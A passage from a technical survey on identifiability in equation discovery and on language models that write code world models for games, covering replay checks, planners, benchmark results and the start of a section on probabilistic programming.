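The constant $c$ is *structurally non-identifiable*, which means that even noise-free data on the measured quantities can't determine it. The same was true of the tank's inflow and its valve constant as long as the water level stayed steady.

A parameter is *practically non-identifiable* when the available data are too noisy or too few to determine it, but better data could. Choosing between a straight line and a square root for the tank's outflow was a similar problem, because a sufficiently accurate meter could have settled it without anyone draining the tank.

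Both definitions assume that a true value exists. The hydrologist Keith Beven used an older word, *equifinality*, for cases where this is doubtful. Models of river basins simplify the ground so heavily that none of them is true, and many combinations of structure and parameter values reproduce the measured flow about equally well. A hydrologist then has a set of acceptable models and no reason to expect that better data will reduce it to one.

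### Sloppy parameters

Parameters can fall anywhere in a wide range between well determined and undetermined, and systems biologists have measured this range. They calculate how quickly a model's fit gets worse as its parameters move away from their best values in every direction. The result is a matrix whose eigenvectors are combinations of parameters and whose eigenvalues measure how sensitive the fit is to each combination. For the tank at a steady level, the combination that raises the inflow and the valve constant by the same percentage has an eigenvalue of zero.

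In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined one model in detail and then sixteen others from the literature, and found few eigenvalues that were exactly zero. In all seventeen models, the eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten, a pattern they call *sloppy*. If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, the corresponding combination of parameters can change a thousand times as much for the same loss of fit.

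Measuring the parameters one by one is an inefficient solution, as *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) also notes. Suppose an engineer measures the tank's inflow and valve constant separately, each to within 5 percent. The predicted steady level could still be 22 percent too high, because it depends on the square of their ratio. Measuring a steady level of one metre to within a centimetre would determine the ratio to within about half a percent.

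Sloppiness is therefore harmless when the model predicts the same kind of data it was fitted to. It becomes a problem when only one parameter changes, as when a drug slows a single reaction, because the prediction may then depend on a combination of parameters that the data constrained poorly.

### When only one equation fits

Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, worked out when only one equation fits a recording. If two different equations fit, with right-hand sides $F$ and $G$, then $F-G$ is zero at every recorded state. Conversely, if some allowed function $H$ is zero at every recorded state but not everywhere, then $F+H$ fits as well as $F$ does. The equation is therefore unique exactly when the class of allowed functions contains no such $H$. This holds for any class in which adding or subtracting two members gives another member.

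For the unit circle, $x^2+y^2-1$ is such a function, and whether it causes trouble depends on the class:

| Allowed equations | Condition for a unique fit | Does the circle meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no variable is a fixed combination of the others | yes |
| Polynomial | no polynomial except zero vanishes on all the data | no |
| Analytic | no analytic function except zero vanishes on all the data | no |
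| Continuous | the data come arbitrarily close to every possible state | no |

*Analytic* functions, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, are those that a power series describes near every point. The values of such a function on a small region determine it everywhere.

The harmonic oscillator is the only linear equation of its kind that fits its circle, but infinitely many polynomial equations also fit it. If the modeller allows a higher derivative, so do infinitely many linear equations. A sine wave $u$ satisfies $u'''=-u'+k\,(u''+u)$ for any $k$, because $u''+u$ is zero. When $k$ is positive, this equation also has solutions that grow like $e^{kt}$.

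In a system with a single variable, the data usually fit only one equation. An analytic function of one variable that is zero along a whole interval is zero everywhere, so only one analytic outflow law can fit an exact recording of a tank as it drains.

Scholl and colleagues also give the example of a *soliton*, a single hump of water that travels at constant speed without changing shape. It satisfies the Korteweg–de Vries equation, in which taller humps travel faster, and also a much simpler equation in which every shape moves at the same speed. An algorithm can't determine which equation is right using data from only one soliton, so it also needs data from a second one of a different height.

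### Why a conserved quantity blocks discovery

In *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) applied this test to whole classes of moving systems. They call a system discoverable if some recording, or finite set of recordings, matches only one equation in the chosen class.

A *conserved quantity* is a function of the state that never changes during the motion, such as the energy of a frictionless spring. If $G$ is conserved and starts at $G_0$, then $G-G_0$ is zero along the whole path but not elsewhere. It can therefore serve as $H$, so the system isn't discoverable in the analytic class.

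No finite number of recordings removes the ambiguity. If an experimenter records the oscillator at distances 1 and 2, the factor $(r^2-1)(r^2-4)$ is zero on both circles, so the modeller can add any multiple of it to the equations without changing the fit. Each new recording adds another factor to the product.

A recording of a single closed loop is never enough to identify the equations either, even in a system that conserves nothing. The oscillator with $c=-1$ loses or gains energy until it reaches the circle, but a recording made on the circle can't distinguish it from the other oscillators. A recording of its return after a push can, because the path winds towards the circle without ever closing and crosses each line through the centre infinitely often. An analytic function that is zero at all those crossings must be zero along the whole line. Since this holds for every such line, the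 function is zero everywhere. Shumaylov and colleagues use this argument for an oscillator with friction, whose path spirals in to the centre.

In principle, then, an oscillator is discoverable if and only if it has some friction. The two SINDy variants in the previous section had trouble with a damped oscillator because their recordings were short and noisy. An exact, endless recording would have determined the equation.

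### Why the Lorenz system passes

The Lorenz system has three variables, and its path eventually comes arbitrarily close to every point of a set called the Lorenz attractor. This set consists of infinitely many thin layers and has a fractal dimension of about 2.06. An analytic function of three variables that is not zero everywhere can be zero on a set of dimension 2 at most, such as a surface. It therefore cannot be zero on the whole attractor, so only one analytic equation fits.

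The estimated dimension is only slightly above 2, but mathematicians had already proved that the dimension exceeds 2, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the estimate. No such proof exists for other chaotic systems, such as the Rössler system, whose estimated dimension is 2.01. The result also depends on the class of equations considered. The attractor leaves most of the space empty, so many continuous equations fit the same path.

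The paper's subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, overstates its theorems, since the oscillator with friction meets their conditions without being chaotic. But chaos does make a path explore widely, and Shumaylov and colleagues showed the effect by simulating Lorenz-96, a 40-variable system that becomes chaotic when its driving force exceeds about 4.2. They fitted equations to recordings of different lengths and tested them on states drawn from a wider range. The equations generalised only when the system was chaotic.

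For the Hénon–Heiles system, a simplified, energy-conserving model of a star moving through a galaxy, the relative error never fell below about 0.9, however long the recording. The library contained all the true terms, but the fitting method was ridge regression, which spreads weight over interchangeable terms instead of choosing a few. A sparse method might have found the right equations from the same data.

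Most test sets for equation discovery consist largely of chaotic systems, so good results on them may not carry over to machines. Engineers generally design machines to be stable and predictable, so several equations can fit their ordinary operating data equally well.

### What the modeller has to know

Prior knowledge can restore uniqueness by narrowing the class of candidate equations. Suppose a physicist knows that $dx/dt=-y$, because $y$ is the negative of the velocity, and that the force depends only on position. The second equation must then have the form $dy/dt=f(x)$. One lap of the unit circle covers every position from −1 to 1, which determines the analytic function $f$. The prior knowledge alone rules out every nonzero $c$.

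Conservation of energy alone is weaker, because it keeps the point on whichever circle it starts from but doesn't determine its speed on circles that nobody has recorded. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that one recording is enough if the modeller also knows the speed at each distance. In a second version, the modeller knows that the distance is constant and that the equations' matrix of partial derivatives is skew-symmetric. For two variables, skew-symmetry alone forces the equations into the form $(a-ky,\;b+kx)$, leaving three numbers to fit, so here too the modeller supplies most of the answer.

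Extending a law beyond the recorded data also depends heavily on assuming that the law is analytic. A spring that hits a stop at $x=1.2$ follows the usual law up to that point and a different one beyond it. Motion on the unit circle never reaches the stop, so the stop doesn't affect any recording of it.

### Sparse linear systems

A theorem from 2014 implies that almost every linear system $dx/dt=Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix of constants, is identifiable from a single exact recording. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) point out in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* that "almost every" refers to matrices with no zeros. In most biological and social networks, each variable affects only a few others, so most entries of $A$ are zero and the theorem does not guarantee that these systems are identifiable.

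They consider random matrices with $n$ variables in which each entry is zero with probability $p$. The probability that the system can't be identified from any single recording is at least

$$1-(1-p^n)^n-n\,p^n(1-p^n)^{n-1}$$

This is the chance that at least two rows contain only zeros, which means that at least two variables never change. Suppose two genes have constant activity and both affect a third. A recording determines their combined effect but not the share of each, so a biologist can't use it to predict what happens when one of them is switched off.

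With ten variables, the formula gives 29 percent when $p$ is 0.8 and 91 percent when $p$ is 0.9. Large systems go from almost always identifiable to almost never identifiable as $p$ rises past about $1-\ln(n)/n$. A published network of 1,690 poplar genes has 99.7 percent zeros, just above its threshold of 99.6 percent, and one of 1,222 *E. coli* genes is also above its threshold. Real gene networks are neither random nor linear, so these comparisons are only a warning that such networks may not be identifiable.

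Casolo and colleagues then ran SINDy and a neural-network method on simulated systems with 3 to 50 variables, and kept only the models that reproduced the recorded data well. The sparser the true system was, the more often these models were wrong about which variables affect which. The one exception was SINDy on small, very sparse systems, because it tends to delete terms and the true equations had few. An experimenter who can choose the starting states can identify any linear system, since any two different matrices produce different trajectories from at least one starting state.

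### The case for restricted searches

Practical methods search a short library of terms rather than all analytic functions, prefer equations with few terms, and often use many recordings. Shumaylov and colleagues accept that such methods can succeed on systems that aren't chaotic. For example, two exact recordings of the oscillator, on circles of different radii, determine its equations uniquely among all those with terms up to cubic, because a nonzero polynomial that vanishes on both circles has a quadratic factor for each and so a degree of at least four. Identifying the true equations this way requires assuming that they contain no higher terms.

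With only one circle, a cubic library leaves infinitely many perfect fits, and the algorithm's settings choose between them. Least-squares routines commonly return the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\tfrac23y-\tfrac13x^2y-\tfrac13y^3$$

With a threshold of 0.5, SINDy deletes the last two terms, and refitting gives the familiar $-y$. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps them, and in the resulting model larger circles take less time to complete.

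Preferring few terms leads to the right answer if the weight really is on a frictionless spring. A clock's pendulum behaves more like the case $c=-1$, since the clockwork restores its swing to a fixed size, but a sparse method would still return $c=0$ from a recording of its steady swing. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) addresses the general problem for one family of neural networks that represent formulas. With complete, noiseless data, the method recovers a law that fits and is simplest by the chosen measure, provided the network can express such a law. It recovers the true law only if an additional identifiability condition holds.

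Using many recordings helps only if they include the states that matter. A plant operator may have thousands of recordings of normal operation but none of the disturbance that a safety case has to cover.

Measurement noise also makes ambiguity hard to detect. Readings of the oscillator scatter slightly off the circle, so the extra terms are no longer exactly zero, and a regression returns a definite value of $c$ that comes from measurement errors. *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) presents tests for uniqueness that allow for noise. For linear equations, the tests recognised unique cases at noise levels up to about $10^{-1}$, but ambiguous ones only up to about $10^{-5}$. For a broader class of equations, the limits were about $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. Sometimes a test should report that it cannot decide. Real jolts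 to the system, unlike measurement errors, help determine $c$, because they move the state off the circle, where its response depends on $c$.

### When anyone can build a model

In the past, building a model usually required someone trained to ask whether another model would fit equally well. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) says that biological models may now be built without such a person, because AI coding tools let researchers with no modelling experience combine known equations with a learned component. The learned component can absorb errors in the known equations, so a good fit no longer tests them.

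One example is a simulated drug that lowers blood pressure. A regression estimates the drug's effect from patient data, and the result becomes the learned part of a model of the arteries. One version of the regression includes a measurement that shares one hidden cause with the dose and another with the blood pressure. Including it creates a false association between dose and pressure. This version fits the data best, but the model built from it predicts that raising the dose raises the pressure, when it actually lowers it. Testing on held-out patients from the same population wouldn't expose the error, because the false association holds for them too.

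Language models may make such mistakes easier to miss. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that these models tend to turn a large set of compatible explanations into one fluent account, though how often this happens is an open empirical question. People do this too. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed disease on bad air could point out that foul-smelling districts had more illness and that cleaning them often helped. More cases of the same kind would not have distinguished their theory from germ theory.

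Van Aalst and colleagues recommend fitting many models and reporting the range of their predictions for the planned intervention. If models that fit equally well give different predictions, the data don't determine the answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they do, as it was for SINDy's ensembles. A hundred models fitted to the unit circle, all without the extra terms, would predict that a system pushed to 1.1 stays at 1.1. Pushing the real system once would test that prediction. A later section describes software that chooses such experiments.

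## Code world models: language models that write simulators of games

Games avoid some of the difficulties of modeling physical systems. A board game has a finite list of rules, a computer can record each position exactly, and a player can test a move by making it. Researchers have therefore used games to study *code world models*, programs that compute the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A language model writes the program, usually in Python, and a planner uses it to search for a good sequence of actions. The water tank's `step` function was a small example.

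### A locked door that nobody tried

Take a game on a grid of five columns and five rows. A wall runs down the middle column, with a door at its centre. The player starts on the left at (0, 2), has to fetch a key, and then goes through the door to a goal on the right. Suppose a language model studies recordings of several games and writes this program:

```python
WALL = {(2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 3), (2, 4)}      # the door is at (2, 2)
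KEY, GOAL = (0, 4), (4, 2)
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}

def step(state, action):
    x, y, has_key = state
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    new = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if new in WALL or not (0 <= new[0] < 5 and 0 <= new[1] < 5):
        new = (x, y)                         # blocked: stay put
    has_key = has_key or new == KEY
    return (*new, has_key), new == GOAL      # reaching the goal ends the game
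```

The program has a bug, because it lets a player without the key walk through the door. The real game has one more rule:

```python
    if new == (2, 2) and not has_key:
        new = (x, y)
```

If every player in the recordings fetched the key before trying the door, the program reproduces every recorded move. A *replay check*, which runs the recorded actions through a model and compares its output with the recording, finds no errors.

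In the real game, 116 combinations of position, key possession and action can occur before the player reaches the goal. The program is wrong about one of them, stepping into the door without the key, so its accuracy is above 99 percent. But a planner looking for the shortest route will choose that move. In the program, the goal is four steps to the right, but in the real game that route runs into the locked door, and the shortest route takes eight steps. Planners tend to find such errors because a missing rule often makes a route seem shorter than it is.

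### WorldCoder: fit the record and assume the goal is reachable

An agent that keeps playing can find the missing rule by walking into the door. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built such an agent. Its program has two parts, a function $\hat T$ that predicts the next state and a function $\hat R$ that predicts the reward and whether the goal has been reached. The program has to meet two requirements. First, it must reproduce every recorded step, where the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, arrived in $s'$ and received reward $r$, and $d$ records whether the game ended:

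$$\hat T(s,a)=s'\quad\text{and}\quad\hat R(s,a,s')=(r,d)$$

The second requirement is optimism. According to the program, some sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_\ell$ must lead from the starting state $s_0$ to the goal and a positive reward:

$$s_i=\hat T(s_{i-1},a_i)\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad \hat R(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)=(r,\text{done})\ \text{ with } r>0$$

Many programs fit a short record, and this requirement selects one that gives the agent something to try. For example, if the task is to open a door and the agent has never found a key, the program might predict a reward for touching the key. That reward doesn't exist, but going to the key is still useful, and the program can then be corrected to match the result.

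Optimism is good at exposing bugs that make a game look too easy. The agent would try the locked door and record that it didn't move, and the program would then fail its replay check. Bugs that make the game look too difficult are harder to find. If a program wrongly blocks a shortcut but leaves a longer route open, it still meets both requirements, and the agent will try the shortcut only if one of its occasional random actions leads there.

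When a program fails, GPT-4 receives it with some of the steps it got wrong and writes a new version. WorldCoder also keeps the old versions, so it has to choose which program to repair next. It gives each program a Beta distribution over the chance that a repair will succeed, draws a random value from each distribution, and repairs the program with the highest draw. For a program that explains a share $h$ of the record, the distribution starts with parameters $1+5h$ and $1+5(1-h)$, and each failed repair adds 1 to the second parameter. A program that explains 60 percent of the record starts with a mean of 57 percent, and one that explains half starts at 50 percent. After two failed repairs, the first program's mean drops to 44 percent, and WorldCoder becomes more likely to repair the second.

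Tang and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It built a usable model from its first 50 actions, for about $15 in language-model fees. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data probably included the rules of Sokoban, but when GPT-4 chose moves directly, it solved only 15 percent of basic levels. In Minigrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors, an agent starting from scratch could solve the harder worlds only with the optimism requirement.

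### GIF-MCTS: a tree of programs

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) use a fixed set of recorded episodes instead of letting the agent play. For most environments, the language model receives a written description and ten episodes, five with random actions and five with better but imperfect play.

Their method, GIF-MCTS, arranges candidate programs in a tree and extends it in three ways. *Generate* keeps the opening lines of a program and has the language model rewrite the rest. *Improve* gives the model a step that the program predicted wrongly. *Fix* gives it the error message from a program that crashed and allows three repair attempts. The search concentrates on branches whose programs score well but also returns to less explored ones. The score gives equal weight to how accurately a program predicts the next state,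 the reward and whether the episode ended.

The researchers tested GIF-MCTS on 18 environments, from simple control tasks to simulated robots. They measured each program's accuracy and its usefulness to a planner. A usefulness score of 0 means the planner did as well as random actions, and 1 means it did as well as it would using the real environment. With GPT-4 Turbo and only ten calls per environment, the programs averaged 0.91 for accuracy and 0.81 for usefulness when the actions were discrete choices. When the actions were continuous, such as forces on a robot's joints, the averages were 0.40 and 0.26. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the programs call an existing physics simulator, as ChronoAgentic does.

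Usefulness was consistently lower than accuracy, mainly because few recorded steps end an episode, and even fewer end it in success. A program can get those steps wrong and lose little accuracy, but the planner then has no reward to aim for. In a simplified game about fighting monsters, a program with 71 percent accuracy scored 0.31 for usefulness. With 50 calls instead of ten, accuracy reached 100 percent and usefulness rose to 1.

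### Planning languages and machine-written tests

Some systems write their models in a planning language instead of Python. The best known, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), lists the preconditions and effects of each action. The locked door might look like this:

```
(:action go-through-door
  :precondition (and (at-door) (has-key))
  :effect (and (not (at-door)) (past-door)))
```

Without `(has-key)`, this model would have the same bug as the Python program. An expert can check each line of such a list, but also has to notice what is missing.

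*AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) generates both PDDL and Python models from written descriptions, without recordings of real play. One agent searches the web for details that the description leaves out, and another writes the model. Two more agents test it, one by writing small tests of individual functions and the other by trying to carry out tasks in the simulated world. The agent that wrote the model then repairs whatever failed.

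Hu and colleagues tested Agent2World on 103 PDDL problems, using GPT-4.1-mini. Agent2World produced a valid model for 93.1 percent of them, compared with 78.2 percent for an earlier method that feeds error messages back to the language model up to three times. They also compared each model's contents with a reference, using a score that penalises both missing and extra items. Agent2World scored 87 out of 100 on the basic facts that describe a state and 64 on preconditions, its weakest category.

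On the 18 environments from Dainese and colleagues, again with GPT-4.1-mini, Agent2World and GIF-MCTS had almost the same accuracy for discrete actions, 0.917 and 0.914. But Agent2World's programs scored 0.83 for usefulness, compared with 0.68 for GIF-MCTS's. Testing by execution therefore seems to catch errors that matter to a planner even when they barely affect average accuracy.

Over successive repairs, the formatting errors disappeared and the remaining mistakes were mostly in the dynamics. Agent2World's tests are limited in catching these mistakes because the same language model plays every role. If the description omits a rule and the web search doesn't supply it, the rule will probably be missing from both the world model and its tests.

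### Games of chance

WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS assume that each action has only one possible result. In a game with dice, an exact replay check would reject even a correct simulator, because its rolls would usually differ from the recorded ones.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating chance as an extra player. A dice roll or a dealt card is one of that player's moves, and everything else in the program is deterministic. The replay check can then feed in the recorded roll and compare the results exactly. But it doesn't test how likely the program makes each roll, so a simulator that rolls sixes too often could pass.

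Another approach is to predict probabilities. In *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes hundreds of small programs, each covering one aspect of a game. One might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 when the player presses left on a platform. The system turns each definite prediction into a probability distribution, with most of the probability on the predicted value and a little on the others. It then multiplies the distributions:

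$$p(o_{t+1}\mid\text{history})\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(o_{t+1}\mid\text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $p_i$ is the distribution from program $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. A program that makes no prediction about a quantity gives every value the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2, and the player presses left while standing against a wall. One program predicts −2 because of the key press, and another predicts 0 because of the wall. Each program gives its own prediction a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two values 0.05. With equal weights, −2 and 0 tie at 49 percent. If the second program has twice the weight, the probability of 0 rises to 94 percent.

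The system chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable and discards programs whose weights are very low. It can therefore remove one bad program without rewriting the others. The programs can also use the whole history of the game, including facts that the current frame doesn't show, such as how long the player has been falling.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, using a demonstration of under a minute for each. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very sparse rewards, their agent reached the first reward. An agent using WorldCoder's method didn't, and neither did a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm after 20 million steps. In Pong, their agent lost by about 12 points on average, while the WorldCoder agent lost by about 17. The system works from a list of objects instead of raw pixels, and the researchers had to adjust the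 object detector by hand for both games.

Even in Montezuma's Revenge, only five of nine planning attempts succeeded, and the model predicted the complete next observation correctly in 31 percent of random test frames. Without extra constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, two of nine attempts succeeded, although prediction accuracy was almost the same at 30 percent.

### From a rulebook to an opponent

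In a 2026 paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Lehrach and colleagues apply the method to two-player games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2025, receives the written rules and five recorded games, then writes a simulator with functions for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and what each player can see. Every recorded step becomes a set of tests, and Gemini revises the code until all the tests pass or its budget runs out. The researchers use WorldCoder's method to choose which version to revise.

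Before each move, the finished agent runs 1,000 simulations in the program using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Its opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly from the same rules and recordings. Both sides depended on the same language model, so the comparison shows what the program and the search added.

The agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the games, so Gemini couldn't have seen their code. In the five games without hidden information, including backgammon and Connect Four, the agent beat Gemini every time. It also played about as well as the same planner using the real game code, which suggests that the simulators had few errors that mattered.

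In gin rummy, one of the nine successes, the agent did well mainly because Gemini played very poorly and often forfeited. The game has an intricate scoring phase, and the simulator still failed many of its tests after 500 calls to Gemini. The agent did worse than Gemini only in Hand of war, a new game with hidden information.

### Hidden cards

A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so they have to plan for every hand the opponent might hold. Lehrach and colleagues therefore also ask the language model to write an *inference function*, which takes what one player has seen and done and returns a complete history consistent with it, including the hidden deals and the other players' moves. The planner calls this function repeatedly so that it can search from many possible situations. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires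 a similar function for games with hidden information.

To test the function, the system runs the proposed history through the simulator and checks that the result matches exactly what the player saw and did. A history that passes is possible under the simulator's rules but may not be likely. A function that always gave the opponent a king would pass whenever a king was possible, and the planner would then badly misestimate the value of its bets.

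In the main experiments, the recordings revealed the hidden cards after each game, so the tests could also check how the hidden state changed. Lehrach and colleagues call this setting "open deck". In the harder "closed deck" setting, the recordings contain only one player's observations and actions. The system can check only that an inferred history reproduces those observations and that the program doesn't crash in random play. The recordings don't otherwise constrain the hidden state, so the system has to rely on the written rules and a fixed programming interface to keep that state sensible.

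On new games, the inference function for a bargaining game was right 100 percent of the time with an open deck and 67 percent with a closed one. For Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, accuracy fell only from 100 to 97 percent. The closed-deck agents still matched or beat Gemini, even in Hand of war, where Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the closed deck let the language model choose a simpler representation of the game.

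Tests that check only state changes can't detect a mistake about what the players see. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had a language model write a simulator for a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden information, but left the rule about what is hidden out of the instructions. The program predicted every recorded state change correctly, but its predictions of what a player could see were right in only 2 percent of cases.

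### Twenty-five games without instructions

The agents built by Lehrach and colleagues start with the rules, but ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of turn-based games, provides none. The player sees a grid and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score, which has a maximum of 100, compares the number of actions the agent uses on each completed level with a human baseline. Every experiment uses actions, so careless exploration lowers the score.

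*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that the best AI systems scored below 1 percent on the benchmark in March 2026. Rodionov's agent used OpenAI's Codex, a tool that lets a language model write and run code, to maintain a Python simulator of each game. The agent replayed past games through the simulator, regularly simplified the code, and could stop a plan as soon as a real frame differed from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.

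That agent combined several techniques, so its score didn't show which of them helped. In July 2026, Rodionov separated them in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which compares four variants:

- The *text* variant keeps a written description of how the game works. It can still run Python and write temporary scripts, but doesn't have to maintain a simulator.
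- The *executable* variant must also maintain a simulator and a planner in code, organised however it likes.
- The *simplified* variant also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The *replay-checked* variant adds programs that replay every recorded attempt. They compare each predicted frame with the real one, cell by cell, on a grid of 64 by 64. It also receives templates and a fixed structure for its code.

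Rodionov ran each variant once on all 25 games, with two language models and two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the millions of tokens used, weighted by price.

| Model and effort | Text | Executable | Simplified | Replay-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
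| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

The replay-checked variant had the highest score in all four settings and left the fewest levels unsolved, but it cost 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the text variant. Requiring a simulator without the other techniques lowered the score in three of the four settings. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify.

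A better language model or more effort often made a larger difference than the choice of variant. The average score across the four variants rose from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row.

Rodionov then compared the text and replay-checked variants using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an updated version of the surrounding software. The 25 games have 183 levels, and the human baseline for completing them is 17,135 actions.

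| Variant | Effort | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | extra high | 92.3 | 5 | not reported | 32 |
| Replay-checked | extra high | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text | maximum | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Replay-checked | maximum | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the text variant also finished every level, using 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong coding agent therefore doesn't need a permanent simulator to complete these games, although the replay-checked variant still used fewer actions.

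Some of the margins in the main study are too small to interpret, because each variant played each game only once per setting. In one game, the replay-checked variant with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8, while the text variant scored 90.6. That game alone lowered the replay-checked variant's average relative to the text variant's by 3.4 points, more than its overall lead of 2.3. The consistent ranking is stronger evidence, because if the four variants were equally good, the chance of the same one coming first in all four settings would be about 1 in 64.

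Replay checking may not account for the whole lead, since the templates and fixed structure came with it. Rodionov also didn't test replay checking without simplification. All 25 games are public and came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model might recognise a game from its training data, even though the agents didn't know the names of the games or the benchmark and had no general internet access. The private games would better test how well the agents cope with unfamiliar rules.

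### Rare rules and replay checks

A replay check shows that a program matches the recordings, but not that it is correct in situations they don't contain. If no recording triggers a rule, such as the lock on the door, a program without it gets the same score, just as the extra terms in the oscillator's equations made no difference on the circle. Only written rules or other prior knowledge can then favour the correct program, and a preference for short programs would favour the one without the lock.

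The danger is greatest when a rule is rare in the recordings but common in skilled play. If a rule comes up in a share $r$ of random games, the chance that none of $N$ independent recordings contains it is

$$(1-r)^N$$

Aguilar Martín measured the consequences in a modified version of a small chess-like game that Lehrach and colleagues had introduced. In this version, if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This tie-break decides 2.5 percent of random games but about half of games between competent planners. If 40 random games are recorded, there is a 36 percent chance that the tie-break decides none of them. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 180 recordings, or about 4,600 for a rule that decides one random game in a thousand.

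GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 simulators from instructions that left out the tie-break, each with its own set of recorded random games. All ten programs whose recordings included a game decided by the tie-break failed the replay check, but nine of the other ten passed. A planner using these nine programs scored 34.5 percent against an opponent with the true rules, counting draws as half, while a planner with the true rules scored 49.9 percent.

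GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini never added the tie-break rule to the program, even when shown 54 real examples of it. When Aguilar Martín stated the rule in the instructions, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly at the first attempt. However, each repair method had only one trial, and Rodionov's results show that models of the same generation can work out some rules from play. Rodionov's agents could choose their own experiments and analyse the results in code, which may explain the difference.

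If a game is small enough, a program can check a simulator of it in every reachable state. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe simulator with the real game in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect play. This comparison proves the simulator correct for planning, but it requires a complete and trusted version of the game, and most other games have too many states to check.

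Another remedy is to include skilled play in the recordings. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon, with hidden information and a deliberately faulty inference function. The function passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, yet a planner using it lost every match. Replacing one random game with one played by a competent planner exposed four errors. The competent planner used the correct rules, which a modeller of an unfamiliar system doesn't have.

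## Box's loop with language models: writing statistical models as probabilistic programs

An exact replay check can't test a model of a hospital or a nerve cell, because measurements of them vary from one occasion to the next. Such a model has to give each possible result a probability. Statisticians often build these models through *Box's loop* (named after George Box), their version of the cycle of proposing, fitting, testing and revising. Since 2024, several research groups have used language models to propose and criticise candidate models written as probabilistic programs.

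### Twelve hospitals and one death rate

Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, print a standard test dataset on heart surgery for babies:

| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 47 | 148 | 119 | 810 | 211 | 196 | 148 | 215 | 207 | 97 | 256 | 360 |
| Deaths | 0 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 31 | 14 | 8 | 29 | 24 |

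The simplest program assumes that the risk is the same everywhere:

```python
def one_rate(operations, deaths):
    p = sample(Uniform(0, 1))          # death rate, the same at every hospital
    for n, r in zip(operations, deaths):
        observe(Binomial(n, p), r)     # r deaths in n operations
```

The `sample` line sets the *prior*, which describes the plausible values of $p$ before anyone looks at the data. The `observe` line defines the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded deaths for a given $p$. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior*, which describes the plausible values of $p$ given the data. With 208 deaths in 2,814 operations, the posterior is centred on 7.4 percent and puts 95 percent of its probability between about 6.5 and 8.4 percent.

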